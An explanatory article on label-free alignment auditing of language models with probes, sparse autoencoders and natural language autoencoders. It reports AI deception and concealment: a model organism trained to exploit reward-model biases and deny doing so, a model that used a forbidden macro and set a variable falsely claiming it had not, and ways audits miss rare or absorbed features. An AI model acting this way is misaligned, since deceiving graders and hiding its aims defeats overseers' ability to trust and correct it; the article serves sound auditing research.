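# Auditing AI models with self-supervised representations of their activations

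## What an audit without labels has to find

An alignment audit is a systematic search for tendencies in an AI model that its developers did not intend, such as flattering users, pursuing hidden goals, or behaving well only during training. The AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4 this way before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that audits take researchers a lot of time and that auditors cannot clearly tell whether they have caught everything. Coverage is most uncertain when nobody knows what kind of flaw to expect, because auditors then have no examples for training a detector. One approach is to train a second network, without labels, on the activations (internal numbers) of the audited model, called the target model, and then look for signs of flaws in what the second network learns.

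### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update from that vector and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update on. If $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, the rule is

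$$h_{\ell+1}(t) = h_\ell(t) + f_{\ell+1}\big(h_\ell(1), \dots, h_\ell(t)\big),$$

where $f_{\ell+1}$ stands for whatever layer $\ell+1$ computes. The running total is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, and auditors most often take it from the residual stream. In a model with eight billion parameters it typically holds about 4,000 numbers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens passing through 32 layers leaves some 130 million of them behind. The user sees none of these, only the words that come out at the end.

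A model's activations contain a good deal of recoverable information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that a linear transformation can recover a word's part of speech from its activation, for example. Looking at one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. Many researchers, including Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, therefore start from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

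### Why a probe cannot search

An auditor who knows what to look for usually uses a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, that takes an activation $h$ and returns a score for one property. Training it requires examples with the property and examples without it. The auditor runs the target model on all of them, records the activations, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the examples with the property and low for the rest.

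In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They gave the model short factual statements as if it had written them, each after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They averaged the layer-20 activations over each statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement turned out true. Then they trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had been given.

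The common yardstick for a detector of this kind is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases in the wrong order more than half the time.

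When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same deception dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The probe built from the generic pair of instructions did far worse on some of them, scoring 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A pair written specifically about dishonesty under pressure raised that score to 0.697, but the researchers chose it after seeing every candidate's test results. To make the same choice in advance, an auditor would have to know which type of deception to expect.

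Other probes generalise better beyond their training examples. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) lists earlier successes, including AUROCs above 0.99 on "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on one kind of falsehood also detected politically motivated falsehoods, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. They also detected most models' denials of a hidden goal. But these probes detect only lying, so they miss a model that pursues a bad aim without saying anything false.

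There is also a gap between the label and the thing the label stands for. Researchers often label examples by the instruction they gave, as above, while what they care about is whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common and the model has a reason to lie:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

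where $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. Suppose it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive. The agreement is then 75%, and a probe that identified the instruction perfectly would be wrong about lying in a quarter of cases.

All of this assumes that somebody has named the property. Without a name, there are no labelled examples to fit $w$ to. Anthropic makes a similar point in its work on activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations. It notes that a probe can classify only the property it was trained for. Oracles have a milder form of the same weakness, since somebody has to think of the question. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where a concept is the input ("does this text mention dogs?") from tasks where concepts are the output ("what in these headlines predicts how many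 people click?"). They recommend ordinary supervised methods for the first kind, citing a test on 113 classification tasks in which label-free features added no predictive power to a plain probe.

A label-free detector can work and still catch far fewer unsafe inputs than a supervised one. Chen and colleagues compared a supervised probe with detectors trained only on safe inputs, testing them on toxic text, harmful requests and attacks meant to break a model's safeguards. On LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 and the best label-free detector 0.937. At a threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of safe inputs, however, the probe caught 90% of the unsafe ones and the label-free detector 46%. If one input in a thousand were unsafe, the label-free detector would raise 46 true alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones per 100,000 inputs.

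### Training goals that need no labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose correct answers come from the data itself. Language models are first trained this way, by predicting the next token of a text and comparing the prediction with the actual token. The same method works on activations. For example, Anthropic's activation oracles learn partly by taking an activation from the middle of a document and predicting the words before or after it. This needs no annotators, so it scales to any amount of text.

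Auditors have mostly drawn on four families of objective:

- In sparse dictionary learning, a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.
- In masked or noised prediction, the network sees activations with parts hidden or corrupted and has to restore the original.
- In contrastive learning, the network has to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones.
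- In reconstruction through text, one language model has to describe an activation in words well enough for a second one to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the pair is a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

The hope common to all four is that a network cannot do well at its task without representing what is in the activations, including things no auditor thought to name. For the objectives that rebuild an activation $h$ as $\hat h$, the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

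$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives 0 and a perfect rebuild gives 1. Some papers report the complement, the fraction unexplained (FVU). The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reached an FVE of between 0.6 and 0.8.

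A high FVE gives an auditor little reassurance, because a reconstruction can score 0.99 and still lose a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance, and that concept may be the flaw. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar effect during training. After an early stage in which everything improved, reconstruction kept improving while the text descriptions became less useful for identifying the period a book came from.

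### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question of whether something is wrong with a model can mean at least three things, and a method that helps answer one may be useless for another.

An auditor may want to know whether a model is processing a particular input abnormally. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to check this that starts from a trusted set of inputs, on which the auditor takes the model's behaviour to be normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when other names did. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions with the names that called for correct answers, then used AUROC to measure how well the detectors identified use of the faulty rule on hard questions. The detectors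 did better than chance on average, but none worked across all models and tasks. An alarm also shows only that the input is unusual. When Chen and colleagues mixed two unfamiliar but harmless kinds of text into the normal inputs, their best detector on LLaMA3-8B had an AUROC of 0.712.

An auditor may also want to know whether the model as a whole differs from a reference model, such as the version before fine-tuning. An SAE trained on the target alone can't settle this because, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) points out, it yields a long list of features with no baseline for telling the peculiar ones from those that every similar model has. The paper proposes training one dictionary jointly on several models that researchers have already studied, then fitting each new model to it. However, comparing a model with a reference can't reveal a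 flaw that both share.

An audit also has to find the concepts a model uses but does not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The task forbade macros, but the model used one and set a variable in its script declaring that it had not. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations did, and they described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. A model may also hold information that it cannot report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. Under almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from text descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself.

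Unstated concepts are the hardest of the three to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own measurements of whether a model suspects it is being tested. To score a method properly, researchers need a model whose secret they already know.

### A model built to please its reward model

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test audit methods on it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built the best-known example for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its flaw concerns reward models, which are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of responses, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. If the reward model favors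 odd features in responses, the language model can earn higher scores by producing them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the organism was made from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Its pretraining text included synthetic documents about a fictitious academic paper, supposedly by University of Oxford researchers, listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others are harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to hide that it was doing so.

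Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They note that one of the invented biases is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behaviour. A model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to hide that it does so. In one of their test conversations, a user asked why the model had also expressed a percentage as odds. Before the concealment training, the model blamed biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said that this was a helpful way to express probabilities. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the AI system questioning the model already knew what it was hiding.

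Sheshadri and colleagues also left five biases out of the training that rewarded biased answers, but this training still made the model act on those five more often. Habits learned separately would not spread this way, so the result suggests that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, and an audit has to uncover that aim.

The organism shows why the three questions need separate answers. A trusted set drawn from its everyday replies would already contain biased ones, so an anomaly detector might not flag them. Comparing the organism with the original Haiku 3.5 could turn up chocolate, odds and missing doctors as separate changes, with no sign of the link between them, which the model has learned but does not state.

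Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit a report with identifying the root cause only if it shows that the model has learned of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The auditor can show this by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents that describe the biases, or presenting internal evidence that the model classifies its own behaviour as a case of reward-model bias. The researchers separately score the number of quirks a report lists, so an auditor who catalogued all 47 without finding what connects them would still fail on the root cause.

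## Collecting the activations

In a label-free audit, the auditor runs the target model over a body of text, saves its residual stream at a chosen layer, and trains a second network on the saved activations. Whatever its training objective, the second network can't recover information that the auditor didn't record. For the model organism trained to please reward models, the choices of layer and text each affected whether the tools revealed the aim behind its biases or only the biases.

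### Choosing a layer

Researchers mostly record activations between the middle of the network and its last few layers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because a late layer was expected to contain many features without specialising in next-token prediction. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the middle layer of two Llama models.

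A reasonable default layer can still fail to reveal the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the general quality of their NLAs, which turn an activation into text and back, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each target model. When they tried that depth on the organism, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. NLAs trained at a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?".

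The researchers had a hint about where to look, because earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint and none at later layers. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such hint, so recording several layers seems safer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) did this for one analysis in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, training SAEs roughly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each added layer means another full set of activations and usually another network to train.

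### Choosing the text and the token positions

Researchers usually collect activations from general web text. Luo and colleagues drew one billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. About 95% of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

Such text may lack the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier auditing agents succeeded on the organism when they had an SAE trained on the organism's training data, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents about the Oxford study. The first SAE may have served as a way to search for the incriminating documents, or SAEs may learn only concepts that their training text expresses often and directly. Either explanation would be a problem for an outside auditor without access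 to the model's training data. If the second is right, even a developer who trained the SAE on all of that data could miss an idea that the model had inferred from many documents.

In their own audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE only on generic text. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general concept of reward-model bias. That concept did appear in the output of an NLA trained without the synthetic documents. This is probably because the NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already held what the organism had learned from those documents.

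An auditor who wants to know how a model represents its users needs to include the users' turns in the corpus as well as the assistant's. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on the user's turns. Training on both cut that error by 53–63% without increasing error on the assistant's turns.

Only a few positions within a reply may be informative. On the model organism, the NLA mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, applying the NLA to activations at 50 random tokens from each reply. In a blackmail scenario, this detected less suspicion than the model had openly written, apparently because the replies were thousands of tokens long and the sample rarely included the relevant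 passage.

### Storing or streaming

Activations take up far more room than the text they come from. For one billion tokens at one layer of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number, the sum is

$$10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 8.2 terabytes. The text itself would fit in a few gigabytes. Four layers would need about 33 terabytes.

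Luo and colleagues avoided storing all the activations by using a rolling buffer. One process runs the target model and fills a fixed-size buffer, while another trains on the contents. The pipeline discards each batch after it is used, and the first process supplies more. Storage stays constant however long training lasts, but each new training run requires running the target again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead cached one billion activations of exactly the size used in the calculation above, which let them train five SAE designs on identical data.

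The largest models make both options harder. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording three billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Recording them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. Part of the speedup came from using text prepared in advance, because a model can process the tokens of existing text in parallel but has to generate new ones one by one.

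Fast servers mix tokens from unrelated documents and split long documents into pieces, so Goodfire's software labels each activation with its document and position. Auditors need those labels later because they usually find out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

### Very large activations

A few coordinates of the residual stream can have extremely large values, called "massive activations". *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size within a layer. Vemula (2026) notes in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that they concentrate on the first token in the sequence. They seem to be useful to the model, since they reappeared when Vemula redesigned the residual stream to remove one suspected cause.

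Most reconstruction objectives minimise squared error, and squaring magnifies the imbalance. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the others are around 1. A 1% error on the large coordinate then adds about as much to the loss as reconstructing 100 of the ordinary ones as zero. Subtracting the average activation does not fix this, because the large values occur only on some tokens.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the damage in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If $w$ is its share of the variance, the fraction unexplained splits into two parts:

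$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and the reported error is only about $(1-w)$ times the error on everything else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside PC1, where most of the content is.

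The same direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions got when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. An auditor who read only the top of that ranking would mostly see features specific to one training run.

There are several remedies:

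- Scaling each activation to length 1, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, gives every token the same weight in the loss. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error on raw activations and 1.03 times on normalised ones.
- Leaving out the first token cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, since massive activations also occur elsewhere in the text.
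- Discarding activations of extreme length removed about 0.8% of the data for a published set of Qwen SAEs. It brought the ratio of outside error to total error down from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.
- Subtracting the PC1 component before training, and adding it back to the SAE's output, lowered the error outside PC1 by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in each of the other models tested. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

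Scaling each activation separately loses little because each layer normalises its input before computing anything from it, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. An activation's direction therefore matters far more to the next layer than its length. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant would not change the imbalance. Discarding tokens has a drawback specific to audits, because the second network never learns from what the model was doing at those tokens.

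The problem also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer, where removing it did not make top features recur more often. An auditor who records several layers should measure PC1's share at each.

### Tokens, chunks and turns

So far, each training example has been the activation of one token. Much of that activation has to encode where the token stands in the text and what comes next, so many features of a single-token SAE detect particular words or bits of syntax. Der and colleagues wanted features for a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They averaged the activations over the turn's tokens $T$,

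$$m_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h(t),$$

and trained an otherwise ordinary SAE to rebuild $m_T$. Details that change from token to token largely cancel in the average, while topic and tone persist. Averaging also shrank the training set from 266 million tokens to 1.58 million turns.

One of their examples is the reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The correct answer is 88. The single-token SAE had active features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature that the researchers' labelling model described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example by hand to show the contrast between the two SAEs.

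They also ran a broader comparison on 2,000 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a structured summary of each turn and chose which of two lists of feature descriptions covered it more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons, but the judge was fragile. In a check where the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, the list's win rate fell to 49.1%, about chance. A similarity score that didn't use a judge also ranked turn averages first, but only narrowly.

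Averaging over a turn made texts harder to tell apart. When the judge had to pick which of ten texts matched a feature list, it was right 95.0% of the time with the best single-token lists and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. Averaging can also dilute flaws that show up at only one position. In a 300-token reply, the token that opens the assistant's turn would contribute only 1/300 of the average.

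An auditor cannot train an SAE on single tokens and then use it on turn averages, or the reverse. Der and colleagues divided each SAE's squared error by the mean squared length of the activations, so that always outputting zero would score 1. The single-token SAE scored 0.162 on tokens but 0.355 on turn averages. The turn-averaged SAE scored 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on tokens, which is worse than outputting zero. They also built a nested SAE in which half the dictionary reconstructs the average and the full dictionary reconstructs each token. It scored 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the SAE trained for each, but its feature lists won at most 31.5% of the coverage comparisons.

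Even an average preserves some wording, and an SAE that rebuilds it still gains by representing that wording. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the target as well as the unit. They cut documents into neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran each chunk through Qwen3.5-9B separately, so that neither chunk's activations could contain information taken from the other. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations of two neighbours and $g$ is the SAE, the main parts of two of their losses are

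$$L_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|g(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\big].$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs a chunk's own average activation. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk's average, which favours what the two chunks share, such as their subject, over the words of either. Joint-Chunk uses the whole dictionary to reconstruct the chunk's average and half of the dictionary to predict the neighbour's.

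Cross-Chunk was best at connecting passages with few words in common. Given one chunk and 749 candidates, it placed another chunk from the same document in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best single-token SAE. In a random sample of Mean-Chunk's features, 34.8% represented a meaning and not just a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for a standard single-token SAE.

The most relevant result for auditors concerns backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues picked a backtracking feature from each dictionary, then rewrote test passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two single-token SAEs each detected under 5%. On the original passages, a single-token SAE had the highest detection rate across the five kinds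 of reasoning they tested.

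## Learning a sparse dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the assumption that a large body of text involves many concepts but any one token involves only a few. An SAE's dictionary therefore has many more entries than the activations have dimensions. The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4's activations, had 16 million entries. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and training finds these directions without anyone choosing them in advance.

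### From activation to dictionary and back

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength $z_i$ for each of the $m$ dictionary entries. The decoder adds up the entries' directions $v_i$, weighted by those strengths:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i.$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the two constant vectors $b$ and the directions. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Older forms of dictionary learning searched for the best combination separately for every signal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is too slow for modern language models. An SAE's encoder instead predicts the combination in one step.

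The usual loss has two parts:

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, grows as the SAE uses more of its dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for using less of it.

A case with only two coordinates shows what the second part does. Suppose the dictionary holds three directions of length 1, namely $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.2,1.6)$. There are two simple ways to rebuild it exactly:

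$$(1.2,\,1.6) = 1.2\,(1,0) + 1.6\,(0,1) = 2\,(0.6,\,0.8).$$

Both have zero error, but the first needs two entries and the second only one, of strength 2, so the sparsity term favours the second. That is the right answer if the third direction is a concept in its own right. But the loss would favour it even if the third direction were just shorthand for a combination of the other two, such as "red triangle" when the first stands for "red" and the second for "triangle". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

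### Four ways of enforcing sparsity

The obvious choice for $S(z)$ is L0, the number of non-zero strengths. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because L0 stays constant as a strength changes and jumps only when the strength reaches zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The common designs differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

**L1.** The earliest SAEs for language models penalise the sum of the strengths instead, and use a ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example above, the penalty is 2.8 for the two-entry solution and 2 for the single entry. Training could halve the penalty without changing the output by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers fix each direction's length at 1. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it uses, which researchers call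 shrinkage. For a single feature whose true strength is $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$.

**TopK.** This design drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation. Suppose the encoder in the example scores each direction by its dot product with the activation, giving 1.2, 1.6 and 2. A ReLU would keep all three, and the output would be $(2.4,3.2)$, twice what it should be. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the third, and the reconstruction is exact. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active entries directly, commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, TopK gave better reconstructions than L1 at equal sparsity, and the improvement grew with the size of the dictionary.

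**BatchTopK.** TopK gives every token the same number of entries, however simple or complicated its activation is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ activations. Tokens still use $k$ entries on average, but one of their SAEs used a single entry on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts were for the start-of-text marker, where there is little to represent. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

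**JumpReLU.** Here each entry has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If $u_i$ is the encoder's raw score for entry $i$, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalises L0 itself, the number of active entries. Moving a threshold slightly rarely changes this count for a single activation, but it does change the average over many activations, because a few of them have scores close to the threshold. The method uses those few to estimate the slope of the average. The number of active entries cannot be set directly, so finding the right $\lambda$ takes several training runs.

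The newer designs perform similarly. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at equal sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda got lower error from BatchTopK than from JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest of three settings. The choice of design probably matters less to an auditor than the fact that all four minimise squared error averaged over tokens.

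### Why rare features get left out

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, along a direction of length 1 that no other entry covers. Without an entry for it, the SAE makes an extra squared error of $a^2$ on each of those tokens. Adding the entry therefore saves, per token on average,

$$\text{saving} = p\,a^2.$$

Learning a feature that fires on one token in ten million at strength 5 reduces the average squared reconstruction error by $10^{-7} \times 25 = 0.0000025$. Learning a feature that fires on one token in a hundred at strength 1 reduces it by $10^{-2} \times 1 = 0.01$, which is 4,000 times as much. The rare feature would need a strength of about 316 to match that.

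The rare feature is hard to get into the dictionary mainly because the dictionary has limited room and training fills it with whatever reduces the average error most. There are also few examples to learn from, since the feature would fire about 100 times in a billion tokens. The sparsity penalty matters less, because an entry for the feature would be well worth using on the few tokens where it fires at strength 5.

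Even an entry that had learned the rare feature perfectly might later lose it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts an entry as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. If the rare feature's appearances are independent of one another, its entry would not fire in about 37% of stretches that long. Training then uses dead entries to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. Together with a better starting point for the encoder, this kept dead entries down to 7% in the 16-million-entry SAE, compared with up to 90% in tests without either measure. But it could also pull a correct but rarely active entry towards a more common source of error.

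Dangerous behaviour may well be this rare. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase, or only when it detects a chance to escape oversight, the relevant direction might hardly be active on ordinary web text. The lack of a feature for such behaviour is then weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Rarity may also be why the SAE trained on generic text had no feature for the model organism's general concept of reward-model bias, though the arithmetic doesn't prove this.

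An auditor can increase the saving from the rare feature by choosing text in which it fires more often. In a corpus where it fires on one token in a thousand, the saving rises to 0.025, more than that of the common feature. Changing the weights in the loss can have a similar effect. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE on text embeddings, which are long vectors summarising a passage, with two probabilities attached. The embeddings contributed so much of the squared error that the SAE might have ignored the probabilities, so the researchers scaled the probabilities up to make them 70% of the input's total magnitude. They already knew that these two numbers mattered, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has to guess which text to collect or which inputs to scale up.

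Enlarging the dictionary requires no guesswork, and it should add entries for rarer directions once the common ones are all covered. In practice, many of the new entries are finer and finer versions of existing ones.

### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. An entry for punctuation might be replaced by separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one entry for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the auditor can find all the narrower entries, but it uses up room in the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of the entries in a doubled dictionary represented anything new.

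Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", which had its own entry. The direction of the "short" entry overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first entry's did, but the "short" entry fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" entry badly hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction.

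This happens because of the sparsity term. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the rest of what "short" means, both of length 1 and at right angles. If each has strength 1, the activation for "short" is $s + c$. An auditor would want the dictionary to represent this with two entries, $s$ and $c$, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. But if the dictionary has a "short" entry that points along $(s+c)/\sqrt{2}$, that entry alone can reconstruct the activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

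This saving is possible because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with four known features. Their SAE recovered all four when the features fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only alongside another. They then found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on real language models, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

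Absorption could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose an SAE has a feature for deception, but a separate feature for faked test results has absorbed the general deception direction. The deception feature would not activate when the model faked a result, so anyone watching only that feature would miss it. The usual check for absorption compares a feature with a probe trained on labelled examples of the same concept, so it can't be used for a concept that nobody has named.

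Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, greatly reduce the problem. Bussmann and colleagues put the entries in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|h - \hat h_{1:m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat h_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ entries. (The full loss also has a small term for reviving dead entries.) For Gemma 2 2B, the group sizes $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" comes later, the first group has to represent the S in "short" by itself. A hole in the general feature now increases the error, which removes much of the benefit of absorption.

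With an average of 40 active entries per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one entry per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained a slightly smaller fraction of the variance (0.70 compared with 0.72) and took about 50% longer to train. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for someone who intends to read the features.

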